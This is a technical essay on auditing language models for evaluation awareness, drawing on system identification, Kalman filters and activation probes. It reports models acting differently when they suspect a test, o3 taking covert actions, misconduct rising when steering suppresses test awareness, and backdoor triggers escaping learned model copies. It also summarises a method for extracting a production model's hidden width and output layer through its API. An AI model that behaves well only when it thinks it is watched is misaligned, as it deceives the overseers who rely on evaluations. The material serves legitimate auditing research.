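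A model's statements are also an unreliable guide to what it recognizes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking also changes the model's input, so the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognized the test while it was acting. Methods for reading unspoken awareness from activations are not yet reliable enough to settle this.

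*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

To separate the two rates, an auditor has to change the belief without changing anything else. Suppose the auditor flips a coin before each run to decide whether to intervene, and the intervention lowers recognition from 90% to 50%. Misconduct in the example then rises from 2.8% to 6%. Dividing this 3.2-point rise by the 0.4 fall in recognition gives a gap of 8 points between the two rates, so the misconduct rate must be 2% when the model recognizes the test and 10% when it doesn't. This is the joint input-output method, with the coin flip as r and the belief as u.

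The engineer can measure u, but the auditor has to estimate the belief. If the intervention had actually lowered recognition only to 70%, the same rise would imply a gap of 16 points and a rate of 17.2% without the belief.

### Telling the model whether it is a test

The simplest intervention is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how models' own values bias their answers, and in one experiment it adds a note saying that the prompt is part of an evaluation. The note made models mention the evaluation more often and greatly reduced the bias. *Value Leakage* takes this as evidence that hidden awareness of being tested probably did not cause the original bias, because a model that already knew it was being tested would have had no reason to react to the note. However, a model might also treat the note as a request to behave well, and change its answers without changing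 its belief about whether it is being tested.

A note like this can only raise recognition, so it helps little when recognition is already high. In the example, it would raise recognition from 90% to 100% and lower misconduct from 2.8% to 2%. An auditor would need about 2,900 runs with the note and 2,900 without it for the difference in misconduct to reach twice its sampling error. Even then, the estimated gap between the misconduct rates with and without recognition would be 8 points, give or take 8. An engineer has the same difficulty when a controller cancels the external signal.

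It would be more useful to lower recognition. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then counted the symbol under different instructions. The table gives the share of answers that contained it, in percent:

| Prompts | No statement | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not | Told it is deployment | Activations steered toward deployment |
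|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

A plain statement that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the symbol, while a statement that the model was in deployment had much less effect. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the second statement leaves room for doubt, because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

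These results may be too optimistic for an audit. The training linked the symbol to the idea of evaluation, so a direct statement about evaluation was almost certain to affect it. A model with something to hide might treat the statement as suspicious. The symbol is also of little use in the tests that matter most for safety, where the model acts through software tools. It appeared in at most 6.3% of answers on these tasks, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

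### Editing the model's reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before acting, experimenters can also delete passages in which it suspects a test, or insert such passages, and let it continue from the edited text. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research did both with OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model took covert actions. Deleting such passages raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

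The two edits had opposite effects on the rate. Continuing from text it didn't write might disturb the model's behavior whatever the text says, but that disturbance would push the rate in the same direction both times, so it can't explain both results. Assuming that any edit adds the same number of points to the rate, and that the suspicion shifts the rate equally in both directions, the suspicion accounts for about 8.5 points and the disturbance for about 2.5. This is only a rough calculation, since the starting rates of 13.2% and 24.5% suggest that the two comparisons used different sets of runs.

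The edits may also fail to remove all of the model's suspicion, because deleting a sentence leaves in place the clues that led the model to write it. If the model still recognizes the test without saying so, 24.2% would understate how often o3 acts covertly when it suspects nothing. But the deleted passages may also have contained more than suspicion, such as a reminder of the rules, and the edits would then exaggerate the effect of the belief.

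Other models may react less. Donnelly and colleagues report that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff made similar edits to open models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers. Donnelly and colleagues also cite Aranguri and Bloom, who found that models that mention a test often behave more safely. This is a correlation, so it could arise as it did in the example with crude and subtle scenarios. The o3 experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, but it covers only one model.

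### Suppressing the signs of awareness

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to directly weaken its belief that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, as described in the model's system card (a technical report published with it in February 2026). The researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, such as one in which an AI was being tested and one in which it was talking with a user. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other to get a vector representing the difference, then used it to push the model's activations away from those associated with testing during a range of behavioral tests.

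One of the four vectors Anthropic tried had a clear effect. The model mentioned tests less often, and misconduct rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with harmful instructions and with users who wanted to misuse it. Unprompted deception and power-seeking rose less. In separate tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misconduct stayed near zero. The suppression did not significantly change the model's scores on biology tasks, so Anthropic found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming on them.

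In April, Anthropic reported much the same for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This time, all three vectors raised misconduct moderately. Cooperation with misuse again rose the most, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. On Opus 4.7, released the same month, suppression increased deception and important omissions slightly more than on earlier models, though Anthropic still called the effect modest. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and doesn't always put it into words.

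Steering strongly enough to remove the model's belief that it is being tested may also damage other things. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave empty answers at some combinations of layer and strength. Anthropic limited its steering strength to a tenth of the average size of the activations in the middle layer, roughly the most it could use without garbling the output. It also repeated the experiments with vectors unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. These had much smaller effects on Opus 4.6 than the one effective vector, so steering as such doesn't explain the rise in misconduct.

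The train vectors can't rule out a more specific side effect. Anthropic suggests that the model may recognize misuse partly by asking whether something is a test, and that it would do the same with a real user. Suppressing the idea of a test would then also make the model worse at spotting harmful requests, and the steered model would misbehave more than the unsteered model does in deployment. One check would be to apply the same vector to harmful requests that the model already believes are real. If misconduct rises there too, the vector affects more than the model's belief about being tested.

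The suppression was also incomplete. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 almost stopped mentioning that it might be in a test, but Anthropic's readings of its activations still showed fairly high rates of unspoken awareness. The near-zero blackmail rate could therefore mean that the model wouldn't blackmail anyone, or that it held back because it still knew it was being tested.

Hua, Qin and colleagues tested steering, which adjusts a model's activations, on a model whose deployment behavior they already knew. They had trained it to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering made the model behave during a test as it did with real users. Steering can therefore recover deployment behavior in at least one case, but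 the researchers knew what to look for because they had installed the habit themselves, and an auditor usually doesn't have that knowledge.

### The access each remedy needs

| Intervention | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A statement in the prompt | Text queries, ideally with control of the system prompt | The model may not believe the statement, or may treat it as an instruction |
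| More realistic scenarios | Text queries and a way to estimate how often the model recognizes each version | The scenarios may differ in other ways that affect misconduct |
| Edited reasoning | The raw chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an altered version | Unspoken awareness may remain |
| Suppressed activations | A steerable endpoint with a suitable vector, or the weights | The push may weaken other abilities and leave part of the belief in place |

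An auditor needs more than permission to read a model's reasoning in order to edit it, and Apollo says standard black-box access doesn't allow such edits. Suppression requires even more access, because the auditor has to apply a vector and must first either get it from the company or build it from activations.

None of this access shows how often the model will suspect a test in ordinary use. That depends on what users write, so an auditor would need records of real conversations to estimate it. An auditor who has estimated both misconduct rates can still report a range if the tasks in deployment resemble those in the audit. In the example, the misconduct rate in deployment must lie between 2% and 10%, however often the model suspects a test.

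The rate measured when the model recognizes a test can be useful in itself. Gevers recalls that until the late 1980s, engineers commonly thought they should avoid collecting data with a controller running. They later found that such data are often better for designing a new controller, because the feedback produces the kind of inputs the system will receive in use. Similarly, if a company plans to monitor a model so visibly that the model will always know it is being monitored, an audit under equally visible monitoring is a fair test of how it will behave.

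## Recovering model structure from inputs and outputs

To turn a record of inputs and outputs into a model, Bacher and Madsen first wrote down the physics of their house, then used the data to estimate the parameters. In the 1960s, B. L. Ho and Rudolf Kalman found a method that needs only the data. It works out how many hidden quantities a linear system must have and builds equations for them. The engineer can add physical knowledge afterwards. Language models aren't linear, but researchers have found patterns in their logits that make it possible to adapt Ho and Kalman's idea.

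### Counting states from a pulse

Suppose an engineer sends a single pulse into a system at rest and then reads 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 and 0.7186. This sequence is the system's impulse response. The engineer arranges it in a table, with a different past in each row and a different moment of the future in each column:

| | Reading now | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse just arrived | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
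| Pulse arrived one step ago | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.854 |
| Pulse arrived two steps ago | 1.06 | 0.854 | 0.7186 |

Each row is the row above shifted by one place, which makes this a Hankel matrix. The third row equals 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first. For example, 1.4 · 1.4 − 0.45 · 2 = 1.06. The first two rows aren't multiples of each other, so the rank is 2, and two hidden numbers are enough to explain the response.

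The reason is that past inputs can affect future readings only through the current state. In the notation of the rank test for observability, a pulse that arrived j steps ago leaves the state at AʲB, where B describes how the input enters. The reading i steps from now will be CAⁱ times that state. Every entry in the table is a product of these two factors, so with n states the rank can't exceed n. It equals n if the system is observable and the inputs can steer it to any state. *Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms* (2025) explains that, in general, the rank is the smallest number of states that can reproduce the response. If both hidden quantities were multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the response would be 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on. The rank would be 1, so the method would find only one state.

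The rule that links the rows also gives the decay rates. A quantity that shrinks to r times its value at each step fits the rule only if r² = 1.4r − 0.45, and the solutions are 0.9 and 0.5. A complete model follows if we take z₁ as the present reading and z₂ as what the next reading will be if no more input arrives:

z₁(t+1) = z₂(t) + 2 · u(t)

z₂(t+1) = −0.45 · z₁(t) + 1.4 · z₂(t) + 1.4 · u(t)

y(t) = z₁(t)

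For larger systems, engineers use the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple patterns and gives the strength of each, called its singular value. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. Engineers use the patterns to split the Hankel matrix into one factor for the past and one for the future. They then build a second Hankel matrix that starts one reading later. This matrix has the same two factors with A between them, so they can solve for A.

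### How noise blurs the rank

With real measurements, hardly any singular value is exactly zero. The table below shows how small errors affect the example. The estimated rates come from only the first four readings.

| Readings | Singular values | Estimated rates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.64, 0.139, 0 | 0.90 and 0.50 |
| Rounded to two decimals | 3.64, 0.138, 0.004 | 0.88 and 0.47 |
| 2.00, 1.41, 1.05, 0.86, 0.71 | 3.64, 0.142, 0.021 | 1.47 and 0.67 |

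Every reading in the last row is accurate to within 0.01, yet one estimated rate is 1.47, which would mean that the response grows forever. Longer records and repeated experiments reduce such errors, but the amount of data needed depends on the system. *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory* (Oymak and Ozay, 2018) proves that the method's robustness depends on the smallest singular value that belongs to the system itself, which usually reflects the system's weakest mode of behavior. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), this value can be very small in practice, and the method then needs a great deal of data.

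Engineers choose the rank by looking for a gap in the singular values. After rounding, the second singular value is about 35 times the third, so two states are an easy choice. In the last row, it is only about 7 times the third. When the singular values decline smoothly, there is no gap, and the engineer has to decide how much error to accept.

### Working without a pulse

Engineers can rarely hit a resting system with a clean pulse and wait. Subspace methods do the same job with an ordinary record of varied inputs and outputs. They rely on a fact that the example also shows. If no more input arrives, the next three readings are

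x₁ · (1, 0.9, 0.81) + x₂ · (1, 0.5, 0.25)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two decaying quantities. Whatever happened in the past, the three readings lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. The dimension of that plane is the number of states, and the position on it reveals the state.

Mercère (2024), in *Revisiting gray box model learning and Kalman filtering*, lists the steps for estimating the state-space matrices A, B and C from recorded inputs and outputs. The engineer splits the record into a past and a future at many moments and builds Hankel matrices from both. A matrix factorization then separates the effect of future inputs from what the past already determined. A singular value decomposition of the part determined by the past suggests the number of states and provides an estimate of the state at each moment. The engineer can then use the states, inputs and outputs to find A, B and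 C by ordinary least squares. The method requires sufficiently varied inputs and an observable system whose states the inputs and noise can reach.

### From an arbitrary basis to physical parameters

For all these estimates, any invertible mixture of the recovered states fits the data equally well, as with the change of basis described earlier. The numbers therefore have no physical meaning yet.

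Prior knowledge can supply that meaning. Suppose the engineer knows that the example contains two separate stores and that the sensor reads their sum. Then x₁ + x₂ = z₁ and 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂ = z₂. Just after the pulse, z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 1.4, so the pulse must have added 1 to each store. If the engineer instead knows that the system consists of two identical parts that exchange heat, with a sensor on one of them, the same readings mean the pulse added 2 to the measured part and nothing to the other.

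Mercère applies this idea to simulated data from a motor-driven printer belt, with three states and eight physical constants. An engineer can determine four of these constants from the output only if the other four, including the moving mass and the pulley radius, are already known. Fitting the four unknowns directly requires good starting guesses, so Mercère instead builds a black-box model with a subspace method and looks for the change of basis that makes it match the physical equations. With three states, this change of basis has nine unknown entries, but the known parts of the equations supply enough linear conditions to leave only two numbers to search for.

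The largest error in the four estimated constants was about 8%. When Mercère assumed that the belt's stiffness was also known, linear algebra alone determined the basis, and the largest error fell to about 2%. The method works only if the real system has the assumed form and the unknown parameters enter its equations linearly.

### Measuring a language model's output layer

The simplest counterpart in a language model involves only its output layer. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from 2023, this layer turns d = 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits. If the logits for many prompts are stacked as the rows of a matrix, its rank can't exceed d, so once there are more than d varied prompts, each new row is a linear combination of earlier ones.

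In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to measure the width d of models they could reach only through an API. They first tested the method on six open models and got within 1 of the true width for five. They then found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, spending a few dollars on queries. OpenAI confirmed their results for five of its models but asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

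GPT-2 Small was the exception among the open models. Its width is 768, but its measured width was 757. At the model's usual numerical precision, its final activations varied in only 757 directions. At higher precision they varied in all 768, but the variation was much smaller in about a dozen of them. Rounding hid these weak directions, just as measurement error does in the noise table.

The same decomposition recovers the output layer, up to an unknown d-by-d matrix. Carlini and colleagues did this for ada and babbage for under $20 in total. They also proved that logits alone can never determine the layer exactly, because changes elsewhere in the network can cancel out a rotation of it. In principle, the logits narrow the unknown matrix down to a rotation or reflection, but Carlini and colleagues had no efficient algorithm for this. The output layer is also only a small part of a large model.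 In LLaMA 7B, for instance, it holds about 131 million of roughly 6.7 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to deeper layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent this kind of extraction or make it more expensive. The results are now mostly of historical interest to someone with ordinary API access, but an auditor whose agreement includes complete log-probabilities could still measure the model's width and compare it with what the company has stated. Carlini and colleagues could also detect one common type of normalization from the logits, because it subtracts the mean from the final activations and so removes one dimension.

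A matching width is only modest evidence, because a provider can fake it. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding weak random dimensions.

### A Hankel matrix made of text

The output layer has no memory, so its rank shows how many numbers determine the next token, but not how many the model carries forward from the preceding text. Finding that second number requires examining outputs more than one step ahead, as engineers do with a Hankel matrix.

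Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, define a matrix for this purpose. Each row stands for a history h, which is a piece of text the model has read. Each column stands for a future f, which is a possible continuation, together with a token z that might come after it. The entry is

L(h, f, z) = log p(z | h followed by f) − the average of log p over all tokens

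Log-probabilities differ from logits by a constant, and subtracting the average removes it. Golowich and colleagues call the result the extended logit matrix. Each entry depends only on the joined text, so "The cat" followed by "sat on" gives the same value as "The cat sat" followed by "on". The Hankel matrix has the same property, but for time instead of text.

A made-up model with two tokens, a and b, shows how such a matrix can have a low rank. The model keeps one hidden number x, which starts at 1. Reading a halves x, and reading b flips its sign. The logit for writing a next is x, and the logit for b is −x. The logits for a are then:

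| History | No future | Future: a | Future: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| b | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Every row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1, the size of the hidden state.

This toy is an example of an input-switched affine network, or ISAN, which Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017 as a kind of network that would be easier to interpret. In an ISAN, each token has its own matrix. Reading a token multiplies the state by that token's matrix, and another matrix turns the state into logits:

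x(t) = A(token) · x(t−1)

logits = B · x(t)

For a fixed sequence of tokens, an ISAN is a linear system. Golowich and colleagues proved that a language model is equivalent to an ISAN with d hidden numbers exactly when its extended logit matrices have rank at most d. The matrices A and B may change with the position in the text. The proof resembles the Ho-Kalman method. They choose d histories whose rows span all the others, add a token to each, and write the new rows as linear combinations of the rows for d histories of the new length. The coefficients form the matrix for that token.

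### How low the rank really is

Golowich and colleagues measured the rank for several open models, including two sizes of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and looked at 50 likely tokens after each future. A low rank for the output layer doesn't guarantee that this rank is low, because there are far more futures than single tokens.

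The singular values showed no gap. The i-th value fell off roughly as i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and slightly above 0.5 for most of the other models. When α is above 0.5, a fixed rank achieves a given accuracy however large the matrix grows, but when α is below 0.5, the required rank grows with the matrix. An untrained OLMo model had α = 0.374, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

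An exponent of 0.536 is close to the threshold, and Golowich and colleagues report that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. Nobody can compute the matrix for all possible texts to check whether the pattern holds. Even if it does, accuracy improves slowly. In a later experiment with ranks from 5 to 500, they found that the average error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. A moderate number of hidden quantities therefore captures much of how these models continue a text, but the models are not small linear systems.

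The low-rank pattern depends on taking logarithms of the probabilities. Golowich and colleagues point out that the matrix of plain probabilities is far from low rank, because the likely continuations of two different histories hardly overlap. The logits still show how the model would rate continuations it would almost never write. An auditor who sees only text misses most of this information.

### Learning from samples or from queries

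Even a model with a tiny state can be very hard to learn from its output. Suppose a model outputs 100 random bits and then a final bit that indicates whether a secret subset of the 100 contains an odd number of ones. With some probability, the model flips the final bit. Its logit rank is only 2, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd. Yet someone who only collects finished texts has to find the secret subset among about 10³⁰ possibilities, and cryptographers commonly assume that no efficient algorithm can do this.

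The problem is easy if the auditor can choose the inputs. The auditor can supply 100 zeros and read the log-probabilities of the final bit, then change one zero at a time to a one. The probabilities swap exactly when the changed position belongs to the subset, so 101 queries reveal the subset. In this example, text answers would also work if the auditor repeated each query a few times and the model didn't flip the bit too often. Permission to ask a modest number of well-chosen questions can therefore be more useful than a large archive of past conversations.

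Golowich and colleagues proved that logit queries are enough in general when the rank is exactly low. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) extended the proof to models whose rank is only approximately low. Their algorithm uses a set of histories and a set of futures to predict the logits for new texts. It compares the predictions with the model's answers and adds a future whenever a prediction fails. Because the rank is limited, the algorithm eventually stops needing new futures.

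For a text length T, rank d, vocabulary size V and permitted error ε, the number of queries grows at most as

T¹³ · d⁴ · V⁴ / ε⁴

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For theorists this is efficient, since nothing grows exponentially. But for texts of 20 tokens, a rank of 100, GPT-2's vocabulary and an error of 0.1, it comes to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ queries. The bound is a worst case, and the algorithm may need far fewer in practice.

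A more serious obstacle is that the theorem assumes a much more accurate low-rank approximation than measurements suggest. For an approximation of rank d, it requires the average error to be below about d^(−9.5), while measurements suggest an error of d^(−0.1). At rank 100, the error would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁹, but the measurements suggest 0.6. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any language model that Golowich and colleagues measured. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the learned copy wrote readable sentences with odd lapses, such as a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

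The theorem also assumes that the API returns log-probabilities for every token. An auditor can estimate these by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the magnitude of the logits, because unlikely tokens almost never appear. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could work with only samples from chosen prompts.

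### What an auditor could use

A learned copy would be a compact predictive model in the sense that it summarizes any text in a limited number of state variables. An auditor could use it to estimate and study responses to untried prompts without further queries to the company. The copy could still have many parameters. An ISAN with 100 hidden numbers and GPT-2's vocabulary needs a 100-by-100 matrix for each token, or about 500 million numbers in total, four times the number of weights in the smallest GPT-2.

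Such a copy is also least reliable on rare inputs, where an auditor most needs it, because the guarantees concern average accuracy on texts that the model typically produces. If a trigger phrase appears in 1 of every 10,000 texts, a copy that ignores it is still almost perfect on average. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that part of a model's rank may come from sequences so rare that no algorithm could find them. A backdoor with a secret trigger would depend on such a sequence.

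Comparing two versions of a model is more practical, since it doesn't require a complete copy. An auditor can compute the matrix for both versions using the same histories and futures, and see which rows have changed. If only the rows for medical questions changed, the auditor knows to test those questions further. The comparison has to use the logits or other quantities that don't depend on the choice of basis, because the states recovered from the two versions may be expressed in different bases.

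Similar structure doesn't prove that two models are the same. Golowich and colleagues found that different trained models share many of the same linear relations among histories, probably because they all learned from human language. A model's final normalization confines its logits to an ellipse, and this ellipse is a more distinctive signature.

### A state without labels

After recovering a language model's state, an auditor still has to work out what its numbers stand for, as Mercère did with the printer belt. Mercère could do this because the physical equations had known entries and four constants were known in advance. Nobody has equations for how a goal or an intention to deceive changes from one token to the next, so the auditor has nothing to match the state against and no basis for choosing one mixture of its numbers over another.

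The state is also defined entirely by the text it predicts. Suppose one model gives a false answer because it is mistaken, and another gives the same answer because it is lying. Their recovered states are equivalent if both models would respond the same way to every possible continuation of the conversation. Otherwise the states differ, but an auditor can't tell from the numbers alone which model is lying.

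Activations might help because they can differ even when the text is the same, but they also come without labels. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) group activations by the answers they lead to under later questions. Their method wrongly reported a single shared internal state in 1 of 12 test networks (about 8%), above their 5% limit.

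## Estimating hidden states from partial measurements

Engineers who have a model of a system can run the model alongside the system to track quantities that no sensor measures. An algorithm that does this, called an observer, predicts the next sensor reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and uses the difference to correct its estimate of the hidden state.

Auditors also want to track hidden quantities, such as whether a language model suspects a test or regards what it is doing as cheating. They have some sensors for this but no equations for how a suspicion grows or fades, so they lack one of the engineer's main protections against a bad sensor.

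### Predict, compare, correct

David Luenberger described the basic observer in 1964. With x̂ for the estimated state and A, B and C for the matrices of the state-space model, each step is

x̂(t+1) = A · x̂(t) + B · u(t) + L · (y(t) − C · x̂(t))

The first two terms are the model's prediction. The bracket is the residual, the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one. The gain L sets how far the residual moves the estimate of each hidden quantity.

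Take again the system in which one quantity shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step, another shrinks to 0.5, and the sensor reads their sum. They start at 2 and 3, but the engineer doesn't know this and starts the observer at 0 and 0. With gains of 2.025 and −0.625, two readings are enough:

| Actual reading | Predicted reading | New estimate for the next step | True values at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
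| 5 | 0 | 10.125 and −3.125 | 1.8 and 1.5 |
| 3.3 | 7 | 1.62 and 0.75 | 1.62 and 0.75 |

The first correction overshoots badly because one reading of the sum doesn't determine how it divides between the two quantities. The second correction makes the estimate exact. No other gains work faster, but these gains also amplify measurement errors, so an engineer with a noisy sensor would choose smaller gains and wait longer for an accurate estimate. If both quantities shrank at the same rate, the system would be unobservable, as before, and no gain would help.

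### How much to trust each reading

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, calculates the gain from the uncertainties of the prediction and the reading. Suppose the hidden quantity is constant, and the engineer's best guess before measuring is 0, with a variance of 1. The sensor's noise has a variance of 0.25, and the first reading is 1.

1. Predict: the quantity doesn't change, so the prediction is still 0 with a variance of 1.
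2. Compare: the residual is 1 − 0 = 1.
3. Correct: the gain is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The new estimate is 0 + 0.8 · 1 = 0.8, and the new variance is (1 − 0.8) · 1 = 0.2.

If the second reading is also 1, the gain is only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.25) = 0.44, because the filter now has a better prediction to weigh against the reading. The estimate rises to 0.89 and the variance falls to 0.11.

For a quantity that can drift, the filter adds some variance at every prediction. If it adds 0.1 per step, the variance levels off at about 0.12 and the gain at 0.46, so new readings always affect the estimate.

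### A sensor that is always wrong by the same amount

Now suppose that the sensor reads 0.5 too high and nobody knows it. The true value is 0.5, and the readings average 1.

| Number of readings | Estimate | Stated standard deviation | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.498 |

The error is well within the stated uncertainty after one reading, but ten times the stated standard deviation after 100. The additional data reduce the stated uncertainty while increasing the error. The residuals don't reveal the problem either, because the filter soon predicts readings of about 1, which match the actual readings.

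An engineer who suspects a bias can include it in the model as another unknown. Suppose the bias has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, so that its typical size is 0.5. Then even a million readings that average 1 give an estimate of 0.8 with a variance of 0.2, the same as one unbiased reading of 1 with a noise variance of 0.25. The estimate is imprecise, but its variance is realistic, since the true value lies within one standard deviation.

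To separate a hidden quantity from a sensor's bias, the engineer needs a second sensor with a different bias, a moment when the true value is known, or some knowledge of how the quantity changes. If the quantity shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step while the bias stays constant, two successive readings of 1 and 0.95 are enough to find both. The drop of 0.05 is a tenth of the quantity's value at the first reading, so that value was 0.5 and the bias is 0.5.

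### Disturbances that nobody measures

Some systems also have unrecorded inputs. Suppose people come and go in a house like FlexHouse, each giving off an unknown amount of heat. The heat enters the air, whose temperature the thermometer records. The equation for the envelope's temperature contains only the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so the engineer can estimate the envelope's temperature from the recorded values without knowing how much heat the people give off. If the envelope's temperature moves a tenth of the way toward each of these temperatures per step, an initial error of 5 degrees in the estimate falls to about half a degree after ten steps.

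This is a simple unknown-input observer, which requires two conditions. First, the unknown inputs must affect the very next readings in as many independent ways as there are unknown inputs, so the engineer needs at least one sensor for each. Second, any part of the state that remains uncertain after the engineer eliminates those inputs must either affect the readings or settle on its own.

If the unknown heat entered the walls instead, the first condition would fail because the air thermometer would respond a step too late. The engineer could still estimate the heat from later readings, but the estimate would be delayed and noisier.

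An auditor who computes a single "suspicion" score from a model's activations has one sensor. If the topic, language and tone of the conversation also affect the score, an observer using only that sensor cannot remove these three unknown influences.

### Probes

A probe computes such a score. In its simplest form, the auditor collects activations from prompts that are tests and prompts that aren't, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a vector v, and the score of a new activation a is v · a.

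Suppose a model has two activations, which average (3, 1) on test prompts and (1, 0) on other prompts. The difference v is (2, 1), so the two averages score 7 and 2, and the auditor sets the threshold halfway between them, at 4.5. Suppose also that the first activation tracks the model's suspicion, while the second tracks formal language, which was more common in the test prompts. A real user's very formal prompt produces (1, 4). It scores 6, which is above the threshold, so the probe raises a false alarm.

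This error comes from the assumed relation between the activations and suspicion, so it acts like the 0.5 bias rather than noise. Reading another 500 tokens from the same formal user will produce more false alarms.

A probe's labels usually come from staged situations. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation, with only one stating that the situation was a test. A probe made this way may respond more to the words "this is a test" than to the model's own suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic found its probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with its other method of reading activations.

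The false-positive rate matters most when the behavior is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 answers is deceptive and a probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags 95 deceptive and 999 honest ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. If the false-positive rate rises to 3% in a new setting, the share of correct alarms drops to about 3%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its findings informed misuse-detection probes now running in the public versions of Google's Gemini. Such probes can miss misuse in long texts. If a probe averages its scores across tokens, 20 harmful tokens that each score 5 raise the average of a 10,000-token text by only 0.01. A probe design called multimax addresses this problem, but generalizing broadly also required varied training data. Pairing the probes with a language model prompted to classify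 the text gave the best accuracy with little compute.

Misuse is an easier target to estimate than deception because people can confirm its labels by reading the text, such as a request for help with a nerve agent. Reading a false answer isn't enough to confirm that the model meant to deceive.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe tests for one property, which the auditor has to choose beforehand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that produces open-ended descriptions instead. One modified copy of the model under study, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text, and a second modified copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation, and the trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance.

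This training needs no examples of honest and deceptive behavior, but it also doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often include invented details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the conversation. Claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. The first stage of training also uses summaries by another Claude model, which had to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

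The best evidence for the method comes from cases that researchers could check another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The method's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it answered. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

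Evaluation awareness has no such record to check, so the researchers changed conditions that should make a model more or less suspicious. On Opus 4.6, the readings were higher in evaluations than in ordinary use, rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the activations, and stayed the same or fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

To measure awareness of being tested, researchers picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the readings showed awareness in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions while coding, where Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected anything. The readings also showed awareness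 on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

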